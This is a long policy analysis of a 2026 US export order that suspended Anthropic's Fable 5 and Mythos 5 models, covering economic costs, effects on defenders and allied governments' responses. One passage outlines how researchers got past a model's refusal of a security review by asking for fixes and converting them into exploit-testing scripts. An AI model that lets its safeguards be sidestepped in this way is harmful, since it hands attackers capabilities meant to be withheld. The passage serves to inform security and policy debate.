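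Some reports imply that Anthropic introduced nationality checks. Thubron wrote in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 with such checks before Legion sued, but this cannot be right, because both models were still offline on 23 June. SC Media UK described a "nationality-verification regime" from 1 July. Anthropic announced Fable 5's return to "users globally" without mentioning nationality checks.

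A longer order would place a heavier burden on companies with foreign staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that they might need controls on every internal tool and automated agent that sends data to a restricted model. For example, an engineering firm in Chicago might use software that sends each bug report to Fable 5, and employ an Indian citizen on a work visa. If using a model counts as an export, each report she files could be one, even if she has never heard of Fable 5. The firm would have to find every such connection before it could decide who may use which tools.

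OpenAI's customers faced less disruption two weeks later. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the two restrictions together, but OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back before launch, so its customers waited 13 more days for the model and had no work to undo.

### Anthropic's own losses

The Stack, a technology news site, wrote that the order "will be costing Anthropic huge sums", but gave no figure. Anthropic's accounts allow an estimate of the upper limit. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent in three months, which implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $127 million a day. Eighteen days of Anthropic's total revenue, adjusted upwards because June was busier than April, comes to less than $3 billion.

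The real loss must be far smaller, because Anthropic kept selling all its other models. If customers would have spent a fifth of their money on Fable 5 and instead sent the same work to Opus at half the price, Anthropic would have lost a tenth of its revenue for those days, or a little under $300 million. The one-fifth is a guess, and only Anthropic has the actual figure.

Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the revised prospectus for its sale of shares to the public. The ban began and ended in the second quarter, so the third-quarter loss is weaker evidence of harm than it first appears. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to the cost of renting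 computing power at short notice.

Mowshowitz's explanations for the slower growth are disappointing versions of Opus, a strong rival from OpenAI, a possible summer lull and customers' dislike of Fable's data-retention rule. They do not include the order. The rule predates the order, and Anthropic admitted that it carried "real costs for us with customers". Keeping a powerful model safe enough to sell may therefore have cost Anthropic more business than the 18 days did.

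By the end of the third quarter, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, over 12 times as many as a year earlier. The count is a poor test of whether the June order drove anyone away, because it would still include a customer that had spent $100,000 by May and left in June.

In its prospectus, Anthropic said that it might suffer "material revenue losses" from the government's measures against it in February, during the Pentagon dispute, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Of the June actions, Anthropic said that similar ones could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm". Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, adds that the company warned of restrictions that might last longer or spread to other models. It also admitted that its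 own export compliance had sometimes failed. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warnings show what Anthropic's lawyers thought possible.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tried to put numbers on the risk. It compared its forecasts from before the ban with new ones made on 18 June:

- Its central estimate of Anthropic's annual revenue rate in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion.
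- The chance that Anthropic would sell shares to the public by 21 May 2027 fell from about 88 to about 78 per cent.
- The low end of its range for the company's market value 90 days after listing fell from $750 billion to $627 billion.

After Commerce lifted the controls, FutureSearch raised the low end of its forecast to about $720 billion. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks before the forecast's central date. The forecasts are one forecaster's judgements, and they suggest that Anthropic's worst outcomes became more likely for a while but its expected future hardly changed.

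### Defenders

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, led the open letter in which security executives asked Lutnick to lift the ban, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). SC Media reported that the signatories called the models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They argued that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers.

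Those two claims are in tension. If GPT-5.5 and Opus could do much the same work as Fable 5, then attackers gained little from Fable 5, but defenders also lost little when it became unavailable. The signatories need another reason why defenders lost more than attackers. The best one is that defenders obey the law. A bank's security team stops using a banned model, while a criminal rents a stolen account or settles for a Chinese model.

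Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who had read Amazon's report, gave the most detailed defence of the models in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Amazon's researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws, and asked for a security review. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked for fixes and, through several manual steps, turned the result into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argued that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

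Anthropic's new classifier blocks more harmless requests, which partly supports her argument. Even before the order, Anthropic had deliberately set its filters to refuse some requests it believed were probably innocent, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When a defender's request is refused, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the defender gets a worse answer rather than none. This has continued since the order ended, and Anthropic has not said how often it happens.

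The repair work that stopped in June is hard to measure, but a rough upper limit can be estimated. The first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws with the April model in about eight weeks. At that pace, a two-week halt would delay the discovery of about 2,500. But partners had only just received Mythos 5, and they could presumably keep using the April model, which the order did not name. Many also lacked enough people to write and install repairs, and a team with a thousand known flaws still to fix loses little by finding the next hundred two weeks late.

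Officials had a reasonable case for restricting access. An attacker needs only one working flaw, while defenders have to fix them all, and fixes can take months to reach users. A hole in the safeguards of a model available to anyone with an account could therefore do more damage in two weeks than defenders could undo. This argument depends on attackers lacking anything comparable. In June they had nothing comparable to the model underneath Fable 5, but according to Anthropic's tests they did have access to capabilities comparable to those Amazon's method had unlocked. Officials have published no estimate of what attackers stood to gain. Anthropic said on 12 June that it knew of no bypass that had led to harm.

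### Foreign staff and government testers

Anthropic has not published how many of its employees lost access to the company's own models. Foreigners make up a large share of AI researchers in the United States. The think tank MacroPolo found that, in 2022, about 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Many of those who studied abroad, in China or elsewhere, have since become citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not affect.

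Nobody has said how much the foreign engineers' loss of access slowed Anthropic's work on the classifier that officials were waiting for.

Britain's AISI was evaluating the two models when the order cut off its access, according to The Next Web. It was one of the few outside bodies able to judge how serious the bypass was. Evaluation results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, 84 days after Mythos 5, so an 18-day gap in access took up about a fifth of the period when tests of Mythos 5 were most useful.

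AISI regained access to Mythos 5 and later compared it with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In September, however, Anthropic declined to give AISI Mythos 5.1 before release, although American testing bodies had it, according to a Financial Times report relayed in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. No export order was in force by then, so the June controls do not directly explain the decision. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) includes tests on a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so the exclusion did not last.

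The June restrictions also unsettled delegates from national AI safety institutes who met in Seoul, according to *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026). Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads South Korea's AI Safety Institute, said the delegates wanted the US government to share information earlier, before it took similar action.

### What chip controls have cost American suppliers

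Economists have had several years to study the cost of controls on chips and other goods. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) used supply-chain records to compare American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had placed under export controls with similar companies that had no such customers. The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent more than expected in the weeks after an announcement, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. They were more likely to drop other Chinese customers, including ones that BIS had not restricted, and the researchers found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost business at home or in friendly countries.

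*How Restricting Trade with China Could End US Semiconductor Leadership* (Boston Consulting Group, 2020) estimated which Chinese buyers could switch to other suppliers, and projected that a complete ban on selling them chips would cost American companies 37 per cent of their revenue within several years. Washington never imposed a complete ban, so nobody has been able to check the figure.

Applying the 2.5 per cent figure to Anthropic would be a mistake. The suppliers in the first study lost known customers indefinitely, whereas Anthropic lost two new products for 18 days and had no lawful Chinese customers to lose. Anthropic was also private in June, so it had no share price. It has been listed since November, so if Commerce sent it another letter, economists could measure the market's reaction in the same way.

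Export restrictions can also leave chip companies with stock they have to write off. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the export limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and parts it could no longer use. A provider that switches off a model can run another on the same machines that day, which limits the loss for a company as short of computing power as Anthropic.

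A control can weaken a supplier's position abroad even if its sales don't fall. Nvidia's data-centre revenue from China grew in its 2025 fiscal year, but China's share of the total stayed far below its level before the October 2023 controls, according to a company statement summarised in *FINSKILLOPS* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial filings. Anthropic could have suffered a similar loss abroad despite its twelvefold growth.

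### Losses that outlast an order

The H20 also shows that a company can keep losing sales after a government eases a restriction. The US government began to grant export licences in August 2025, but by then the Chinese government was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia reported insignificant H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October.

Foreign customers have reason to be wary of American AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the June order that the US government can withdraw a commercial model at any time without notice, a risk customers had little reason to plan for before 12 June. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic, writing about the Pentagon dispute, expects some buyers to delay purchases, abandon them or ask for extra contract protections. A hospital in Munich could reasonably ask for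 the same protections against an export order.

No one has published a measurement of this loss of trust. Anthropic could measure it by comparing how many foreign and American customers renewed after June, and researchers could survey companies about whether they now pay for a backup provider. Keeping a second provider ready costs money even if Commerce never sends another letter, because a company has to test its software on both models and repeat the tests whenever either changes.

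The American satellite industry is the usual example of how such restrictions can hurt businesses. In 1999 the United States began to treat commercial satellites as munitions, and the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space responded by selling satellites advertised as free of controlled American parts, including to Chinese operators. American manufacturers then lost market share, but they also faced stronger competitors and a slump in demand, and economists disagree about how much the controls contributed. By the time a law signed in January 2013 allowed the rules to be eased, foreign rivals had had almost 14 years to win customers from American manufacturers.

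## How allies have responded

Most allied governments share the stated aim of the June order, since criminals and spies attack French hospitals as well as American ones, but they object to how Washington pursues it. An American official decides which tools a company in Lyon may use, while the French government has no say and may not be notified, and France bears part of the cost. Europeans made the same complaint about American sanctions on the Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, and Washington lifted the sanctions that year.

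### The Soviet gas pipeline

In the early 1980s, West European companies were building turbines and compressors for a pipeline to bring Soviet gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist rulers declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to European firms that made equipment under American licences, even under contracts already signed.

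The Europeans had also condemned martial law in Poland, and they already worked with the United States to keep military technology from Moscow. But they denied that an American president could cancel European contracts, and noticed that American farmers were still selling grain to the Soviet Union. The European Community told Washington that the ban broke international law. Margaret Thatcher's government, usually Reagan's closest ally, ordered four British companies not to comply. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, a Texas company, to ship its compressors, and a court in The Hague ruled that another American-owned firm had to honour its contract.

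The US government retaliated by cutting several of the companies off from American equipment and technology. In November 1982 Reagan lifted the ban, announcing that the allies had agreed to coordinate their trade policy towards the Soviet Union. The French government denied having agreed to anything. Gas from the pipeline reached Western Europe in 1984.

France could order Dresser's subsidiary to ship the compressors because they were in France. French officials could not requisition Fable 5 in the same way in June 2026, because Anthropic could switch it off from California wherever the servers were.

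### Allies in the second tier

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which capped most countries' purchases of advanced chips, exempted only ten of the EU's 27 members. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) names the other 17, including Poland, the three Baltic states, Austria, Greece and Portugal. Most of them belong to NATO. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), from the law firm Gibson Dunn, lists Cyprus in a more restricted group because American rules class it with countries under an arms embargo.

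In their *Joint Statement*, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the EU commissioners for technology and trade, objected that EU countries were "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Members of the European Parliament added that the rule split the single market, in which goods normally move freely. A German company would have needed American approval to send more than a small yearly allowance of chips to its own site in Wrocław, Poland. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), an industry association, complained that Washington was treating NATO allies unequally.

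Poland protested most strongly. *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) translates the reactions. President Andrzej Duda said the United States had put Poland in "the second basket", and the digital ministry said nobody had consulted it "at any stage". The founder of a Polish AI company called the ranking perhaps the "greatest allied betrayal since World War II".

That seems excessive given how few chips Poland had. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, estimated that the country had about 5,000 advanced AI chips installed, a tenth of what the rule would have let it import by 2027. The cap would have mattered only if Poland had tried to train leading models. Dariusz Standerski, a deputy digital minister, made the more practical objection that officials who plan purchases several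 years ahead can't rely on a ranking that the next American president may change.

According to Gibson Dunn, BIS put countries in the second tier because American officials thought their governments had not yet adopted controls on advanced chips and computing power like those of the closest partners. All EU members apply the same Dual-Use Regulation, though, so any difference between Spain's and Portugal's controls had to be in their national lists or enforcement. PISM found the basis for the classification unclear, and PAP reported in *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* that the Polish embassy had asked Washington to explain it.

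Poland then took part in the American consultation on the rule, which ran until 15 May 2025, as Polskie Radio reported. BIS abandoned the rule on 13 May, citing damaged relations with second-tier countries among its reasons. American chip companies had also lobbied hard against the rule, so allied objections don't fully explain the decision.

### What governments said in June 2026

Lutnick's order did not distinguish between allies and adversaries. It left a French bank in the same position as a Chinese one, which Anthropic already refused to serve. Governments that had resented being placed in the second tier were now excluded entirely.

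Two days later, a European Commission spokesperson said that such controls "should not be discriminatory" against partners (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The spokesperson also called the order another example of why Europe had to strengthen its technological sovereignty, meaning its ability to do without foreign suppliers (News.at, *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic*, 2026). On 15 June, Virkkunen wrote on X that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (News.at, *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle*, 2026). She and Šefčovič had used almost the same words about chips 17 months earlier.

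Britain kept its public criticism mild and lobbied in private. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* (2026) relays a Telegraph report that Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption, and that a source close to Trump put the chance of one at zero. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the government was in touch with Washington, but that American export decisions were not for her to discuss. AISI had tested both models before their release, she pointed out, but this early access had not protected any other British user.

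On 2 June, Canada's AI minister announced that the federal government had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing (Global News, *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says*, 2026). The order ten days later did not name Mythos, the April model, but it barred Canadians from that model's successor. Prime Minister Mark Carney said that "nobody has done anything wrong", but that Canada would be doing wrong if it failed to "build out and diversify" (Fortune, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026).

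The G7 leaders met at Evian in France that week. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, Reuters, 2026) reported that delegates had talked, mainly with Lutnick, about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, told reporters that it was in both sides' interest for citizens and businesses to use the best models safely (*G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*, B.T., 2026). Japan joined the other members in a statement promising closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI.

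None of this gave an ally access. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei and his counterpart at Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, used a closed lunch at the summit to propose an American-led alliance that would set rules for AI, and that the lunch ended without binding commitments. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the Mythos 5 ban but, as Chatham House observed, every organisation on the list was American.

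India and South Korea attended the summit as guests. South Korea had its own grievance because one of its telecoms companies had lost access to the April model over suspected Chinese ties. Kim Myuhng-joo, who relayed the safety institutes' call in Seoul for earlier warning, also told Yoo in July that tighter controls by both China and the United States could leave countries outside the leading group at a strategic disadvantage. This concern differs from the Commission's because an exemption from Lutnick would have settled much of the Commission's complaint but would not affect a decision in Beijing to stop publishing weights.

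The budgets of Japan and India, which both governments drew up before the order, are more informative than anything their leaders said at Evian.

### Negotiating for access while joining Pax Silica

The Commission had negotiated with Anthropic for access to Mythos to study its implications for European security, and when the G7 met no European bank had access either, according to Rose and colleagues. Chatham House presumed on 2 July that the EU would regain access now that Commerce had lifted the controls. But the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had said the day before that it was still seeking access and could meanwhile use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model from OpenAI, another American company, Axios reported.

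In the last full week of June, with the ban still in force, the EU and several European governments signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration begun in December 2025. Its signatories promise to work together on secure supplies of the minerals, chips and other things that AI depends on. Europe still wanted reliable chip supplies after the American government cut off its access to Fable 5, and refusing to sign would not have restored that access.

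Signing the declaration did not guarantee access either. Britain, Japan and South Korea were among the earliest signatories, and India joined in February 2026, but their citizens lost access to both models in June along with everyone else's. The declaration is not a binding treaty, and no signatory could cite it to override a Commerce Department letter.

The EU also had a delegation in the United States to work out the terms of a regular dialogue on technology, which officials expected to cover leading AI models, chip supplies and cybersecurity. Regnier said that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation" in the dialogue. A senior official from the United Arab Emirates told Axios that trusted partners should help design the controls so that everyone applied similar standards.

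By December British ministers still had no agreement to present to Parliament. On 30 November an MP asked whether the foreign secretary had talked to his American counterparts about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next leading model, and about proposals to let the US government temporarily halt AI development. The reply, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), mentioned regular engagement and a November meeting of G7 foreign ministers. The minister added that AISI still tests the most capable models before deployment. That access depends on AISI's relationships with the developers, and in September Anthropic had declined to give it early access to one model.

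### What governments were already building

Politicians presented the shutdown as proof that their countries needed "sovereign AI", a loose term for models, computing power or expertise that a country controls itself. But most of the plans they pointed to predated the order, some by only a few days.

| Measure | When it was announced | Did it come after the order? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| India's national AI programme, over $1 billion | March 2024 | No |
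| South Korea's contest to build a national model | 2025 | No |
| Japan's 2026 budget for domestic models and related work, about ¥387 billion | December 2025 | No |
| The EU's technology sovereignty package | Early June 2026 | No, by days |
| Canada's AI for All strategy | 4 June 2026 | No, by eight days |
| Britain's £1.6 billion for AI companies and hardware | In place by 16 June 2026 | Almost certainly not |
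| The EU's signature of Pax Silica | Late June 2026 | Yes, though talks must have begun earlier |
| Singapore's statement that it will use several providers | July 2026 | Yes |

The Commission promised a Cloud and AI Development Act in April 2025, and the package it unveiled in early June continued that work. The aim is to increase European computing capacity and let public bodies favour suppliers that foreign governments cannot easily reach. The Commission can only propose the law. Parliament and the member governments must agree on it, which usually takes more than a year, so it could not have helped anyone in 2026.

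Some purchasing rules were already changing. In October 2025 the Commission opened a €180 million tender for its own cloud services that scored bidders partly on their independence from foreign control. ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) notes that France had begun moving civil servants from Zoom and Microsoft Teams to a French video system. By January 2026, France's armed forces ministry had also signed a framework agreement with the Paris developer Mistral. These decisions owed more to earlier shocks, including the loss of the International Criminal Court prosecutor's email account, than to what happened to Fable 5.

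Canada's strategy came closest to anticipating the June order. The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) is dated 5 June, a week before the order. New Space Economy's *Why Does the Anthropic Restriction Make Sovereign AI Harder to Ignore* (2026) describes plans for a world-leading supercomputer by 2031, cheaper access to computing power for small firms and an alliance of like-minded countries that would take Canada "from reliance to resilience". Cohere, a Toronto developer that Ottawa has backed with public money, bought the German start-up Aleph Alpha earlier in the year. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called the order a "massive wake-up call", according to BetaKit's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*. He also attended the G7 to promote an alternative to relying on US models.

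British ministers don't propose to build a rival to Fable 5. The minister told the Lords that sovereignty meant holding parts of the supply chain that other countries cannot do without, and most of the £1.6 billion goes to hardware. Lionel Tarassenko, a peer who advises the Alan Turing Institute, argued for a British model that would cost "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". Such a model could probably do much routine public-sector work but would be unlikely to find software flaws the way Mythos does. In July a House of Commons committee warned that Britain might not be able to "count even on its allies" for technology, according to the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026).

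South Korea has had to decide what counts as a sovereign AI model. Its government chose five teams in August 2025 to compete to build a national model from scratch. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because one component of Naver's model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Many of the quickest ways to replace an American service would also fail that standard.

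Nearly all these programmes also run on American-designed chips, so they replace dependence on American models with dependence on American chips. Dependence on chips is less risky, because Washington can refuse the next shipment but can't switch off a data centre in Seoul that already has its chips, the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5.

### Europe's legal countermeasures

The EU has two laws for resisting foreign economic pressure, and both fit a refusal to serve badly.

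The Blocking Statute dates from 1996, when the United States was trying to punish foreign companies for doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids European companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex, and lets them claim damages for losses those laws cause. The annex covers certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran but not the export-control powers that Lutnick used, though the Commission could propose adding them.

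The closest case began in 2018, when Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Hamburg, after the United States restored its sanctions on Iran. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company need not normally explain why it ends a contract. But if the evidence suggests that the company is obeying an American law that the EU bars companies from obeying, it must prove that it had another reason. The court also told national judges to consider whether forcing the company to keep the customer would cost it too much.

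Anthropic's European customers sign contracts with its Irish subsidiary, which has to obey the Statute. If the Commission had added Lutnick's powers to the annex, a judge in Dublin could perhaps have awarded the engineer's company damages, but could hardly have made the subsidiary supply a model that its parent in San Francisco had switched off. The Statute would fit a side effect of the order better. Lutnick also restricted transfers between foreign countries, so a French consultancy might have shut its Moroccan contractors out of a tool built on Fable 5. The Statute is meant to prevent European companies from obeying American law in this way.

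The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets the EU retaliate when a foreign government restricts, or threatens to restrict, trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change its policy. The Commission investigates, normally for up to four months. Member governments then have eight to ten weeks to decide by qualified majority whether the measure is coercion. If talks with the foreign government fail, the EU can impose tariffs, shut foreign firms out of public contracts or restrict their services. In January 2026, Emmanuel Macron urged the EU to use the instrument when Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland, but Trump withdrew the threat within days.

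In June Lutnick wanted better safeguards from Anthropic and asked nothing of Europe, so the order lacked the demand that the law requires. The case would be different if Washington offered access to Mythos in exchange for changes to the EU's AI Act or its rules for large online platforms. This is plausible, because in December 2025 the US trade representative's office threatened European service companies, including Mistral, over the EU's treatment of American technology firms. Regnier's remark that European legislation was not negotiable suggests that the Commission saw this possibility.

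Even then the instrument would be slow. The June order ended after 18 days, while the EU might need six months just to establish that coercion had occurred. The Commission would also have to show that a foreign state was responsible, which is harder when officials privately ask a company to delay a release, as they did with OpenAI, than when they send a letter. Retaliation would also harm Europeans, since their hospitals and banks use the services the EU could restrict. And it would restore the engineer's access only if the US government gave way.

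### The American answer

The argument for the controls is that allies benefit too. A hacker who got past Fable 5's safeguards could have attacked a Spanish power company as easily as one in Texas, and the United States was the only government able to shut the model down within hours. One member of the House of Lords made this case on 16 June, saying that the US government had acted urgently on a security flaw, with no hidden motive and using the law available to it, and that American companies had also lost access to the models.

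This is a good defence of a short, complete shutdown, but a much weaker one of the last four days of the controls, from 26 June, when American utilities and agencies could use Mythos 5 to repair their systems and European ones could not. If the aim was to protect allies, Lutnick had a reason to include some of their defenders on his list. He may have doubted how well foreign organisations protect their accounts, given the trouble over the South Korean telecoms company, but he did not explain his choices.

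Trump told Axios that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe was losing its way as a place for entrepreneurs. On this view, allies can complain, but they will come back because nobody else offers anything as good.

Singapore, which depends heavily on foreign technology, gave the most useful official reply. Its digital ministry told parliament on 7 July that access to the leading models helps with advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these uses make up a small share of demand and that good enough models are already available for most industry, government and research work (MDDI, 2026). If that is right, American leverage over allies is strong in advanced research and cybersecurity and weak elsewhere. Even where it is strong, it fades within months, since the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated network attacks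 by December.

But a European government may not want a Chinese substitute. Tarassenko told the Lords that Britain should not rely on Chinese open models "for obvious reasons". Running the weights on a British server keeps the prompts in Britain, but it doesn't rule out flaws or biases that the developer trained in. So for a security agency, the American claim that allies have no equal substitute is stronger than the benchmark scores suggest.

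Singapore's remedy is to keep several providers. A company that could switch from Anthropic to OpenAI would have coped fairly well with the June order, because Lutnick wrote to Anthropic but not to OpenAI. Switching would help less if the US government restricted every leading American model. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI was withholding GPT-5.6 from almost all its customers at the US government's request.
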